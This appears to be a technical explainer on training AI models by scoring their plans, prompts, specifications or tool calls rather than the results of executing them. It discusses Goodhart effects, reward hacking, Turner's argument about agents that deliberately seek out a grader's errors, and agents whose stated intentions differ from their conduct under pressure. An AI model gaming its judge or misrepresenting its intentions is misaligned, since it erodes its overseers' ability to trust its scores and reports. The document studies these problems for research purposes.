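# Rewarding a Model's Plans or Specifications Instead of Their Results

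## What does it mean to reward a plan instead of its result?

Developers train many AI systems by scoring the text they write and adjusting the systems to make high-scoring text more likely. When a system answers a reader's question, the text is the finished product. But often the text is a step toward something else, such as a prompt for an image generator, a plan for a research team, or a command that changes a database. The developer can then score either the text itself or the result of acting on it. Scoring the text is usually cheaper and safer. But text can look better than it works, so a system rewarded for how its text looks may improve only how it looks.

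### The chain from artifact to result

A model receives a task and writes an *artifact*: a prompt, a plan, a tool call (a structured command to another piece of software), a program, a specification or a statement of what the model intends to do. An *executor* then acts on the artifact. The executor may be a code interpreter, an image generator, another model or a person. This produces the *result*, such as a picture, a changed database or a finished experiment. A *judge*, which may be a person, a model or a program, assigns a score.

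Given a task x, a model writes an artifact a, such as a plan, and an executor produces the result E(a) from it. A *reward on the artifact* is a score J(x, a), which the judge can compute as soon as the model stops writing. A *reward on the result* is a score J(x, E(a)), which the judge can compute only after the executor has finished. A judge that scores a plan may think hard about its consequences, but it can only predict the result, not observe it.

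Prompts for image generators are a simple case. In *RePrompt*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied language models that expand a user's short request into a detailed prompt. The prompt is the plan, the image generator is the executor and the picture is the result. Someone who reads only the prompt cannot see how a particular generator will handle it. For the request "a photo of a couch below a vase", existing models wrote rich descriptions that led to physically implausible pictures. When the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rewrote requests for the generator FLUX, the score for placing objects correctly rose from 0.18 to 0.47, but the score for drawing the right number of them fell from 0.75 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues trained their own prompt writer on a score for the picture, plus points for the format and length of the text, so a single reward can cover both the plan and its result.

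Research plans take much longer to execute. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write them. One of their tasks was to plan an automated method for improving the documentation that language models read before using software tools. To execute the plan, a team would build the method, and the result would be its measured effect. The judge, a language model with a checklist, can confirm that the plan includes a rule for when to stop revising the documentation, but not whether the revised documentation is any better.

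A program that nobody has run is also an artifact. Its executor is a compiler or interpreter, and its result is the program's behavior. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi et al., 2026) surveys training methods for code, some of which score a program by its textual similarity to a reference solution. These methods can give an almost perfect score to a program that is useless because one comparison sign is reversed.

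Developers who want stronger guarantees write a formal specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, and use software called a verifier to prove that the code meets it. Here the executor is whoever writes code to the specification, increasingly a model, and the result is the finished program. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a specification for sorting a list that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the verifier reports success because it has no access to the original request. A judge that reads the specification can also miss such flaws. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a model judging its own specifications approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but were shown to be wrong by concrete test cases.

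When a model states an intention, the model itself must later carry it out. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, asked three models how they would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then tested them in such a conflict. All three said they would comply fully with the policy, but under pressure some complied significantly less often than others. A judge who reads only the stated intentions cannot tell which models will follow them. In *R2A-Sales* (2026), a benchmark for sales agents, eight models scored far higher on static tests of rule compliance (89.9% to 99.1%) than on compliance in action (3.0% to 17.3%), although nobody has established how high the score for action could go.

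### How a score changes a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, using a numerical reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. Over many attempts, the robot becomes more likely to choose the actions that brought more reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that with language models, a whole answer usually counts as one action and receives one score. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable.

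Sometimes a program can compute the score, for instance by checking a sum. When no program can, developers often train a *reward model*. People compare pairs of answers, and a network learns to score answers so that the one people preferred tends to score higher. A larger gap between two scores means a higher predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Developers can also prompt an existing language model to act as the judge. Goel and colleagues gave their judge seven general guidelines, on matters such as cost and overlooked flaws, and ten criteria for each task, which another model had extracted from a published paper on the same problem. The share of criteria that a plan satisfied went into its reward.

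Both Goel and colleagues and Wu and colleagues train with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same task, and the procedure compares them with one another. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four plans score 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the best plan has an advantage of about 1.67 and the worst has −1. Scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.54 would give the same advantages. Small differences in a judge's scores within a group can therefore affect training as much as large ones, whether or not they have anything to do with the plans' results.

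A developer can also optimize against a judge without training anything. In *best-of-n selection*, the model writes n answers, the judge scores them, and the developer gives the user the one with the highest score.

### Why developers score artifacts

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal way to evaluate a research plan is to carry it out. Their training set for machine learning alone contains 6,872 research goals. With four candidate plans for each goal, a single pass through the set would require more than 27,000 research projects. Generating pictures is much faster, and Wu and colleagues completed their whole training run, including picture generation, in about six hours on eight graphics processors.

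Executing a plan can also do harm. Goel and colleagues point to medicine, where nobody can build a faithful simulator and testing the flawed plans a model writes early in training would raise ethical concerns. An agent that practices on a live system might send money to the wrong account or permanently delete records.

Even where execution is safe, a model may learn slowly from it. Masud and colleagues regard running the code as the most faithful signal for most programming tasks, but they note that this feedback is often sparse and varies considerably from run to run, and that testing a whole software repository takes substantial resources. Sparse feedback is a particular problem under GRPO. If all four programs in a group fail their tests and score zero, none scores above the group's average, and the model learns nothing from them. A similarity score would still rank the four. Some artifacts,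 such as the half-finished line that a code editor offers to complete, do not run at all.

In long tasks, it is hard to tell which decisions earned the reward. This is the credit assignment problem, which *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sets out to address. For example, an agent that plans a trip may make dozens of decisions and receive one reward at the end. A score on an individual tool call or an early plan comes soon after the decision it concerns.

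Another reason some safety researchers have for keeping results out of the reward is that a model then has less to gain from consequences its overseers did not foresee.

### A gap and its exploitation

Masud and colleagues advise developers who use a substitute score to check that it tracks eventual success. A score that predicts results poorly leaves a *gap*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a "proxy gap" for each output as its true value minus its score. Such a gap can exist even when nothing is being optimized for the score. For example, a teacher who overrates neat handwriting misjudges some essays even if no pupil has noticed the preference.

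*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way the designer did not want. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for minimizing visible clutter, which could hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. Wang and colleagues use the term only for cases where optimization shifts a model toward outputs that score high while their true value falls. In these cases, optimization makes the judge's errors more common because it favors outputs that the judge overrates.

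How readily a gap in a judge's assessment leads to exploitation depends on what the judge misses and how hard the optimization searches. Suppose a judge rates 98 of 100 plans correctly, none above 8 out of 10, and gives a 9 to the other two, which are flawed but impressively worded. A developer who picks a plan at random will get one of these two 2% of the time, while a developer who picks the highest-rated plan will get one every time, even though the judge is equally accurate in both cases.

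Researchers can sometimes identify what a reward encourages before any training takes place. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines medical answers graded with checklists that add up points for each criterion. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care gets as many points as a reminder to stay hydrated, which takes no clinical reasoning. The researchers altered an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analyzing it raised the reward considerably, and recommending an unwarranted high-risk test did not lower it. These results measure a gap between reward and answer quality and suggest which behaviors training would reinforce.

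To show exploitation, researchers have to compare scores with results as optimization proceeds. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, did this in text versions of simple test environments, where the reward the agent receives leaves out a hidden safety objective. Training directly on the received reward widened the gap between that reward and the hidden one. The evidence from research plans is less complete. In early experiments, Goel and colleagues saw their model's plans grow much longer during training, and they responded with a strict length limit. They had expected the growth because a longer plan is more likely to touch on each criterion and language model judges tend to score longer plans higher. The growth looks like exploitation, but nobody could tell without carrying out the plans whether the longer ones would have worked any worse.

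### Results are measurements too

Rewarding the result still requires a way to judge it, and that judgment can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of repairs to real open-source software, counts a repair as successful if it passes a set of tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) applied stronger tests to 11,041 repairs that had passed, all from the thirty highest-ranked agents, and rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. In one task, the original tests tried only text passwords, so 25 repairs that failed on other kinds of input were counted as successful.

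Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the task description never mentions, so working code fails. Others cover so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes pass. A model trained on such tests would learn partly from wrong scores, even though every program it wrote was executed. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after the audit.

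## When does the gap between plan and result invite exploitation?

Every judge makes mistakes, whether it reads plans or tests finished programs. If the model can cause those mistakes, it may learn to raise its score while its results get worse. Random mistakes mostly just leave the developer with a plan that works less well than its score suggested.

### A judge that errs at random

Suppose that the true value V of a plan, meaning how good its result would be, follows a standard normal distribution. The average plan is worth 0, and about two thirds of plans are worth between −1 and 1. The judge gives each plan the score

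S = V + error

where the error is also standard normal and has nothing to do with the plan. A developer collects 100 plans and carries out the one with the highest score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winning score averages about 3.55.

The winning plan is worth about 1.77 on average, half of the 3.55 a developer would expect from its score. Value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of any score is error. The winner is still better than a plan picked at random, which would be worth 0 on average, and even a perfect judge would have found one worth only 2.51.

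This disappointment is called the *optimizer's curse*. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that it arises even when every estimate is right on average. Their simplest example (quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*) has three options that are all worth exactly zero. The estimates have a standard deviation of one, and the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed with new simulations that the effect shrinks when the options differ more in true value. This happens because a clearly better option can win without a lucky estimate.

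Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate toward what such options are usually worth, and pulling harder when the estimate is less reliable. In the example of the 100 plans, this means halving every score, which corrects the developer's expectations but leaves the same plan on top. The choice changes only if the judge is less reliable about some plans than others. Suppose one plan scores 3 and the judge's error on plans of that type has a variance of 1, while another scores 4 with an error variance of 4. The corrected scores are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and 4 × 1/5 = 0.8, so the plan with the lower original score has the higher expected value. To make this correction, the developer has to know how large the judge's errors are.

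### When harder selection makes results worse

The optimizer's curse is a mild case of *Goodhart's law*, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, following Manheim and Garrabrant. In *regressional* Goodhart, score and value correlate imperfectly, as they do for the 100 plans. In *extremal* Goodhart, the score tracks value among typical plans but not among the unusual ones that hard optimization finds. In *causal* Goodhart, someone raises the score by changing something that does not affect the value. In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure for its own ends.

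How much harm selection does depends on how the judge's errors relate to value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a formula for normally distributed values and errors. Let a be the variance of the values, b the variance of the errors and c the covariance between them. For a high threshold m, the average value of the plans that score above m is approximately

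m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives half the score, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi call such cases "benign". The correlation between score and value fades among the highest-scoring plans, but their average value keeps rising.

They state this result for values that vary more than the errors do, and the condition matters. Suppose the errors have a variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5 with value, so that the judge tends to overrate bad plans. This could happen if plans that leave out the difficulties read better but work worse. The fraction in the formula becomes −0.25. The scores have the same spread as before, so the best of 100 plans still scores about 3.55, but it is now worth about −0.89. The developer could not tell this judge from the harmless one by the scores alone, and would have to carry out some of the plans to find out.

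A small trial would probably expose that judge, because it also tends to rank ordinary plans backwards. Rare, large errors are harder to notice. Suppose a judge errs at random as in the first example, but always gives a score of 20 to plans that contain a certain phrase. One plan in a thousand contains the phrase, and all of these plans are worth 0. The table shows the average value of the highest-scoring plan.

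| Plans scored | Random errors only | One plan in 1,000 contains the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 5,000 | 2.60 | 0.02 |

The flaw does little harm with 10 or 100 plans, but with 5,000 the winning plan almost certainly contains the phrase. A developer who tested the judge on 100 plans would have about a 90% chance of missing the flaw.

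Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar rise and fall in 2023 when they optimized against learned reward models. The reward model's score kept rising while true performance peaked and then declined, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts. They measured "true" performance with another, fixed reward model that stood in for human judgment, so the experiment is weaker evidence about when the decline would begin with real people. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures such a decline by comparing the true reward at full optimization with the highest true reward along the way.

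*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, because that would require a mathematical statement of the true goal. This is a serious obstacle for a goal like human flourishing, but less so when the artifact is a program or an image prompt. The developer can then execute a sample during optimization and stop when the results get worse, although the measure of the results may have its own flaws.

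*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies what happens as selection becomes extremely strong. It distinguishes a "weak" law, under which over-optimizing a measure is useless for the true goal, from a "strong" law, under which it is harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how quickly large errors become rare. Errors many times larger than usual almost never occur when errors are normally distributed, but they occasionally do when the distribution has a *heavy tail*. An extremely high score is then more likely to come from a very large error than from an exceptionally good plan.

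El-Mhamdi and Hoang assumed that the errors were independent of value. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped this assumption and worked through an example in which the errors have a heavy tail and worse plans tend to receive larger errors. There, the average value of the plans that score above m falls in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b now measures how thin the tail is. With b = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the average value to a quarter. A thinner tail makes the value fall faster here, so the effect of selecting high-scoring plans depends on which plans the judge overrates as well as on the shape of the tail.

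### When the model can influence the error

In all these examples, the plans already exist and the developer chooses among them. Training also changes what the model writes. Suppose a model has one unit of effort to divide between substance, x, and presentation, p, so that x + p = 1. The result is worth x. The judge cannot fully separate the two and gives the score

score = x + 2p

Putting all the effort into substance gives a score of 1 and a result of 1, while putting it all into presentation gives a score of 2 and a result of 0. Each unit of effort moved from substance to presentation takes one point off the score and adds two, so the highest score comes with the worst result.

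Now suppose the judge gives less credit for presentation:

score = x + 0.5p

Moving a unit of effort from substance to presentation now loses one point and gains only half a point, so the model scores highest by putting all its effort into substance. The judge is still biased, since it rewards presentation that does nothing for the result, but the model can't raise its score by exploiting that bias. It can do so when a unit of effort adds more to the score through presentation than through substance.

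The condition depends on the task as well as the judge. If the task becomes harder, so that a unit of effort produces only 0.4 units of substance, the score becomes 0.4x + 0.5p. Effort spent on presentation then once again raises the score more than effort spent on substance, even though the judge has not changed. A judge that is safe on easy tasks may therefore be unsafe on hard ones.

The model can learn to exploit the gap without thinking about the judge. Under GRPO, a training method that compares several answers to the same task, some variation between answers is enough. Suppose four plans spend a share p of their effort on presentation, with p equal to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With the score x + 2p, they receive 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the last plan more likely, although its result is the worst of the four. The next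 group of plans will tend to contain more presentation, and the process repeats. With the score x + 0.5p, the order of the advantages is reversed.

The all-or-nothing answer comes from assuming that every unit of effort adds the same amount to the score. In practice, the first hour spent on a plan's wording probably helps more than the tenth. Suppose that the result is √x and the score is √x + k√p, where x is the effort put into substance and p the effort put into presentation. The score is then highest when substance gets a share 1/(1 + k²) of the effort, which is 20% for k = 2 and 80% for k = 0.5. Any credit for presentation now diverts some effort from substance, and presentation gets more than half of the effort when k exceeds 1.

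The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that employees with several duties shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this result to AI. In their model, a task has many qualities, the judge scores only some of them, and effort on each has diminishing returns. The agent responds partly to the score and partly to the developer's true goal, with weights λ and 1 − λ. They prove that such an agent always produces a worse overall result than it could have with the same effort.

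For each quality, Wang and Huang define a distortion index, which compares the weight the agent gives to it with the weight the developer would want. If the judge scores the quality, the index is

λ × (judge's weight / true weight) + (1 − λ)

If the judge does not score a quality, its index is 1 − λ. With λ = 0.8, a quality that the judge values at twice its true worth has an index of 1.8, and an unscored one has an index of 0.2. Wang and Huang suggest that developers calculate the index before deployment to see where a model is likely to cut corners. The index is more useful for comparing qualities than for judging one alone, because a quality with a much higher index can draw effort away from another whose index is also above 1. Wang and Huang's claim that an index above 1 means too much effort, given equal returns to effort, therefore does not hold in general.

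They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs its own check. If every pair matters, an agent with 10 tools needs 55 checks, 10 for individual tools and 45 for pairs. An agent with 100 tools needs 5,050. A developer who builds five checks per tool would cover 91% of what the first agent needs (50 of 55) and about 10% of what the second needs (500 of 5,050).

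The argument assumes that the judge scores some qualities separately and gives no weight to the others. That fits a checklist for plans well but a test of the end result less well, because one score that depends on the result can reflect many qualities at once. For example, if an agent passes the wrong customer number from one tool to another, a check that the right customer received the refund will catch the mistake without a separate check for that pair of tools.

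### Four conditions for exploitation

These examples suggest that a gap in an artifact's score leads to exploitation when four conditions hold:

1. Some feature of the artifact raises the score without improving the result, and raises it more cheaply than real improvement would.
2. The model can find that feature.
3. Optimization is strong enough to make the feature common.
4. No later check corrects the score.

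Before any training, developers can alter artifacts and score them again to estimate whether a feature raises the score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with medical answers. To learn whether the feature also improves the result, developers have to execute some artifacts with and without it.

Whether the model can find the feature depends on what it already writes, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that appears at least occasionally. One pass through Goel and colleagues' machine learning goals, with four plans per goal, produces about 27,000 research plans. A trick that appears in one plan in a thousand would turn up about 27 times, while one that appears in one plan in a million would have less than a 3% chance of turning up. These odds change if the model can reason about how the judge works and write the trick deliberately.

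The strength of optimization depends on how many plans or specifications compete, how long training lasts and how the judge's score is used. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that the risk of a main system exploiting a helper, such as a model that judges its work, depends partly on the main system's abilities and computing resources. Exploitation is also more likely if the helper provides the main system's training signal, and less likely if the main system is optimized for something largely independent of the helper's output. A judge that works well as a monitor may therefore work badly as a source of reward.

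A later check does not have to cover every artifact. In the effort model, suppose the developer carries out a random share q of the plans and replaces their scores with their results. The expected score is then

(1 − q)(x + 2p) + qx = x + 2(1 − q)p

Presentation stops being worthwhile once 2(1 − q) falls below 1, so the developer has to carry out more than half the plans. If presentation earned 1.1 points per unit instead of 2, carrying out slightly more than 9% would be enough. A heavier penalty for plans that fail the check would lower both thresholds. This calculation assumes that the check is accurate and that the model cannot tell which plans the developer will carry out.

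### Turner's argument against aiming at evaluations

The effort model does not specify what the trained model is trying to do. The trained model may have picked up a habit of polished writing without any goal concerning the judge. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner considers a model that does have such a goal. He describes an actor that proposes plans and a grader, his word for a judge, that predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. The developers want diamonds, so they try to make the actor want plans that the grader rates highly.

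If the developers succeed, the actor's goal is to get high ratings. It will produce real diamonds only as long as that is the best way to get those ratings, and it will prefer any plan that fools the grader into giving a higher number. So an actor that has learned exactly what its developers tried to teach it looks for the grader's errors on purpose. In the table above, selection found the magic phrase by chance, in one plan out of a thousand, but an actor that understands the grader could write the phrase in its first plan.

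Turner denies that this is just a slightly inaccurate goal. He imagines two diamond fanatics, one who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white, and expects that both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent. He thinks an AI that cared only about *evaluations* of diamond production would not, because its goal concerns the grader's output rather than diamonds. He also compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing what the mother would evaluate as working hard. Only the second child has a reason to look for ways to fool her.

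He adds that the design wastes effort, since one part of the system tries to trick the grader while another tries to resist. He personally estimates about a 95% chance that developers will fail to train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about a 90% chance even if the grader is somewhat smarter. The essay offers thought experiments but no measurements.

Turner's argument depends on how many options the agent can search through. He thinks the problem would be manageable for an agent that chooses from a very short list of actions. It disappears if the grader only approves a few plans that people wrote in advance, because the agent then has no way to fool it. But he expects that three-paragraph descriptions leave enough room for smart agents to find text that misleads the grader. Many of the plans that developers now reward are at least that long.

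### The replies

Rohin Shah, who like Turner later contributed to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), replied in the comments. He agreed that an agent of this kind would favor plans that the grader overrates. But he disagreed that developers should therefore give the agent its own values, since that can go wrong too. A mother trying to teach her child to value hard work might instead teach the child to value *challenging* work, and the child might then enroll in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Developers who reward an AI for making diamonds might accidentally reward it for making pictures of diamonds.

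Turner answered that values do not have to be perfect. He thinks of a value as a collection of influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. If an agent loses the habit of adding diamonds to plans that could easily include them, it will make fewer diamonds in those situations, but it will not turn against diamonds. Shah replied that he was worried about an agent pursuing the wrong value with all its intelligence, not about a missing habit. An agent that developers rewarded for thinking about "pretty, transparent rocks" might later fill the universe with clear quartz. This is a different error from the one Turner addressed, in which the agent pursues the right thing with uneven strength.

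Shah also argued that the grader does not have to be perfect, only robust enough that this particular actor cannot exploit its remaining errors. A grader that is uncertain whether diamonds or sapphires are better can also give the highest rating to a plan that would help settle the question, whereas developers who instill a value directly have to decide during training which stones to reward. Wei Dai, who had objected to an earlier essay in the series, suggested that a careful evaluator could spend nearly all its time improving itself and refuse to rate any plan it could not assess safely.

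Turner objects to such improvements because the actor still has every reason to search for the remaining errors. Charles Foster, another participant, said that a self-improving grader would need to rate at least one plan that makes it more reliable above every plan that tricks it. Giving high ratings to plans that improve reliability is not enough, because the actor will choose a trick that is rated higher.

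Another reply is that real systems do not search through all possible plans. Turner agrees, and this is part of his case. A person who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that feels best is using a grader, but that feeling is not their goal. In private correspondence, the commenter tailcalled pointed out that even the hard-working child could make a terrible choice, such as asking a friend to perform brain surgery on him to improve his concentration. Turner accepted that the child can overrate a plan in this way, but the child is not looking for plans that he will overrate.

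Shah thought an agent could be unsafe even if it considered only two or three plans, because something has to produce those plans. The consequences are easier to predict if the plans resemble ones people have tried before, but developers will eventually want new ones. His point applies to language models trained for many rounds on a judge's scores. Such a model may write only one plan when someone uses it, but training has already searched through thousands of plans and shaped the model around those that scored well.

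### How an agent thinks and how it was trained

Foster pointed out that much of the disagreement comes from two separate questions: how the finished agent should make decisions, and how developers can get an agent that decides that way. Turner's essay is about the first question, and he explicitly excludes the ordinary practice of rewarding an agent during training. A reward for touching a diamond changes the agent's habits of thought, but it does not necessarily make the agent want rewards or the approval of whoever gives them.

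Shah replied that a comparison between the two designs has to include both questions, because what matters is whether the whole process leads to good outcomes. Foster argued that developers have to instill one goal correctly whether the agent wants diamonds or high ratings, but that getting diamonds from an agent that wants high ratings also requires a grader it cannot fool. Shah expected the extra difficulty to be small, because developers need much the same tools to evaluate plans well as to instill values well. Foster had said earlier that an agent that aims at ratings might be the best design, though he thought it unlikely, and that the best methods would probably use a grader during training.

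The effort model shows why the questions are hard to separate in practice. One agent might want the result, x, while another wants the score. If the score is x + 0.5p, both put all their effort into substance, so their training scores can't be used to tell them apart. If they later face a judge that gives x + 2p, only the agent that wants the score switches to presentation.

But if the developer uses the score x + 2p to keep *training* the agent that wants the result, the agent's good intentions may not last. Whenever it happens to put a little more effort into presentation, it receives a higher reward, and training makes that behavior more likely even if the agent doesn't want high scores.

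## Does matching a reference tool call teach a model to use the tool?

A tool call is short and has a fixed format, so a program of a few lines can score it, and confident wording doesn't affect the score. But the program only compares the model's call with a *reference call*, a call that the training data list as correct. Nobody runs the tool, so the score may not reflect what the call would have done.

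### Scoring a call without running it

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to cancel an order. The model should call the shop's cancellation tool with the order number, the reason and the refund method as arguments. The judge parses the text of the model's call into the tool's name and the names and values of the arguments, then compares each of these with the reference call.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, add up two scores. The format score is 1 if the output contains the required parts in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness score starts from a count of points: up to one for the tool names, up to one per reference call for the argument names, and one for each correct argument value. A formula then converts the points to a scale from −3 to 3:

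correctness = 6 × (points earned / points possible) − 3

The cancellation has five possible points (1 + 1 + 3). A call that gets only the order number wrong earns four of them, so its correctness score is 1.8. With the format point, it gets 2.8 out of a possible 4.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, give the model a reward of 1 if its output has the right format and its call matches the reference in the tool name and every argument, and 0 otherwise. The order of the arguments does not matter.

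Both teams split tasks that need several calls into separate exercises. In each exercise, the model receives the recorded history up to some point and has to produce the next call, so during training it never has to deal with the results of its own earlier mistakes.

### A nearly correct call can do harm

Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, give partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. When the reference contains one call, the rule is

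score = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × tool name + 0.5 × share of correct arguments

The score drops by 0.1 for each call beyond the number in the reference. A cancellation with the wrong order number would cancel a stranger's order if someone ran it, but it gets two of three arguments right, so it scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83. If the shop also had a general tool for editing orders, a single call to it could set the right order's status to "cancelled", as the customer asked, but that call would score only 0.2, for its format.

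Under GRPO, these scores can push the model in the wrong direction. Suppose one of four attempts matches the reference, two have the wrong order number and one uses the editing tool. The scores are 1, 0.83, 0.83 and 0.2, and the advantages are about 0.93, 0.38, 0.38 and −1.69. Training then makes the model more likely to cancel the wrong order and less likely to use the editing tool, which would have worked.

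The correct call still scores highest, so a model that can find the right order number earns a higher reward by doing so. Partial credit matters more when the number is hard to find, such as in a long list of past orders, because the model can earn most of the reward without it by choosing the right tool and filling in the easy arguments.

The all-or-nothing rule gives 0 to the stranger's cancellation. A model can score 1 only by writing the same call as the reference, so a harmful call is rewarded only if the reference is wrong. But the rule also gives 0 to the working call to the editing tool. Errors of this type don't give the model a way to exploit the reward, though they train it to avoid valid alternatives.

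### Experiments on partial credit disagree

Zhang and colleagues compared their all-or-nothing rule with one that gave 0.2 for the right format and another 0.2 for the right tool name, even if the call was wrong. On the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used set of tool-calling tests, the model trained with the all-or-nothing rule scored 84.82% and the one trained with partial credit scored 82.58%. The difference was larger on real-world requests (80.38% against 76.61%) than on synthetic ones (89.25% against 88.54%). Zhang and colleagues attribute the all-or-nothing rule's advantage to reduced reward hacking, because partial credit may teach a model to get the format and tool name right without getting the call right. The scores are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. A direct test would count how often each model makes wrong calls that have the right format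 or tool name.

Qian and colleagues found the opposite. When they replaced their detailed score with an all-or-nothing one, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 46.20% to 36.72% on BFCL, and a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 52.98% to 51.40%. Most of the smaller model's loss came from requests where it should not have called a tool. Its accuracy at recognizing that the available tools were irrelevant dropped from 56.44% to 12.24%, while its accuracy on one set of synthetic calls barely changed.

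The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Zhang and colleagues prepared about 70,000 training examples, while Qian and colleagues used 4,000. The partial-credit rule that Zhang and colleagues tested also gave no credit for correct arguments, which are often the hardest part of the call. Qian and colleagues rewarded each correct argument, so attempts can earn different rewards for GRPO to compare even when every attempt in a group is wrong.

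### The right arguments for the wrong tool

*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness of adding up points, "credit leakage", in which a call to the wrong tool can earn points for its arguments. Suppose the model calls a tool that starts a return instead of the one that cancels the order, and both tools take the same three arguments. Under the formula in *ToolRL*, the call loses one point for the tool name and keeps the other four. It scores 2.8, the same as the cancellation with the wrong order number.

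Liu and colleagues *gate* this credit, so arguments count only if the tool name is right. The correct name is worth 0.4, a complete set of argument names adds 0.3, and a complete set of correct values adds another 0.3. With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 72.19% on API-Bank, a benchmark of tool use in conversation, compared with 65.33% using the reward of Qian and colleagues in the same set-up. That set-up also selected training examples by their current difficulty for the model. When the model trained on all the examples instead, the new reward's advantage shrank from 6.86 points to 2.35 (66.67% against 64.32%).

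The gate may not have produced the gain. The new reward also uses different weights and gives credit for argument values only if all of them are right, and Liu and colleagues did not test it with only the gate removed. *ToolSample* (2025) describes the reward of Qian and colleagues as counting argument names only when the tool name is correct, but the published formula does not include this condition. If the code that Liu and colleagues ran includes it, the gate had little leakage to stop.

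The gate also doesn't affect the call with the stranger's order, which still scores 0.7 out of 1 because it has the right tool name and argument names. The reward doesn't penalize an unwanted second call either, although *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) warns that rewarding only coverage of the reference calls encourages a model to make more calls.

### What a model can learn from running its tools

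In *SpaceTools*, Chen, Uy and colleagues (2025) compared call matching with training in which the tools actually ran. They taught a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about the positions of objects in pictures, using tools that point to an object, trace its outline or estimate its distance. In the interactive version, the model called these tools during training and received a reward for its final answer. For the comparison, Chen and colleagues split recorded solutions by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, into single steps and applied the all-or-nothing rule to each call. Final answers earned the same reward as in the interactive version.

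The interactive version averaged 52.48% on three tests, and the call-matching version averaged 38.06%. But the interactive version also learned from demonstrations, a quarter of which came from another model that had practiced with a pointing tool. Without that quarter, it scored 41.68%, which is 3.62 points more than the call-matching version. Even this smaller gap may not come only from running the tools, because the interactive version began by imitating complete solutions, and Chen and colleagues mention no such stage for the call-matching version. A model that only imitated Claude's solutions scored 39.19%, slightly more than the one trained by call matching.

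The tools in this experiment make mistakes, so a model can learn something from using them. A pointing tool, for instance, may mark the wrong object. Chen and colleagues observed that their trained model sometimes switched to a second pointing tool when it was unsure of the first, or fell back on its own estimate when a tool failed. A reference call records only what Claude did after the results Claude received, so it contains no information about what to do when the model's own call goes wrong.

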